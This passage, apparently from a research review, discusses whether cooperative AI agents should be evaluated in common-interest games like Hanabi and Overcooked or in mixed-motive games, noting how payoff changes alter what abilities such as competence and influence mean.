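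- **Disclosure.** A Hanabi player holds back a hint only to save a token or to give a more useful one. The agents in EnactToM also had to consider what their partners might do with the information.
- **Division of gains.** A single score cannot show that one player made all the concessions, as the order 1 agents did in Colored Trails.
- **Resistance to exploitation.** Full, the Hanabi agent that plays a hinted card whenever it might be playable, does well with partners who want to win. A partner who wanted to lose could use up its three lives with three misleading hints.

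There is still a good argument for starting with common-interest games. Most mixed-motive games include a coordination problem. For example, hunters have to arrive at the same stag, and negotiators both lose if they overlook something they agree on. An agent that cannot coordinate with a partner who shares all its goals is unlikely to coordinate with one who shares only some of them. Even the best model in EnactToM failed almost half the standard cooperative tasks, which involved no private goals. A shared score also makes failures easier to diagnose, because neither greed nor deceit can explain them.

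The opposing argument is that a change in payoffs can reverse the effect of an ability. Competence makes a partner more useful in Hanabi, but in Coins it counted against the agent. Influence that earns both players points in Overcooked would lower the person's score if only the agent received the bonus. A ranking by shared score could favour agents that are easy to exploit, since trusting every message and accommodating every partner works well as long as nobody takes advantage of it.

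Common-interest experiments are reasonable evidence about how well an agent can predict its partner, but very weak evidence about what it does with its predictions. In a cooking game, researchers could study both by keeping the kitchen, agents and people the same and changing only who gets the points for each soup. Studies that compare shared and partly conflicting interests have so far changed the game or the task along with the payoffs.
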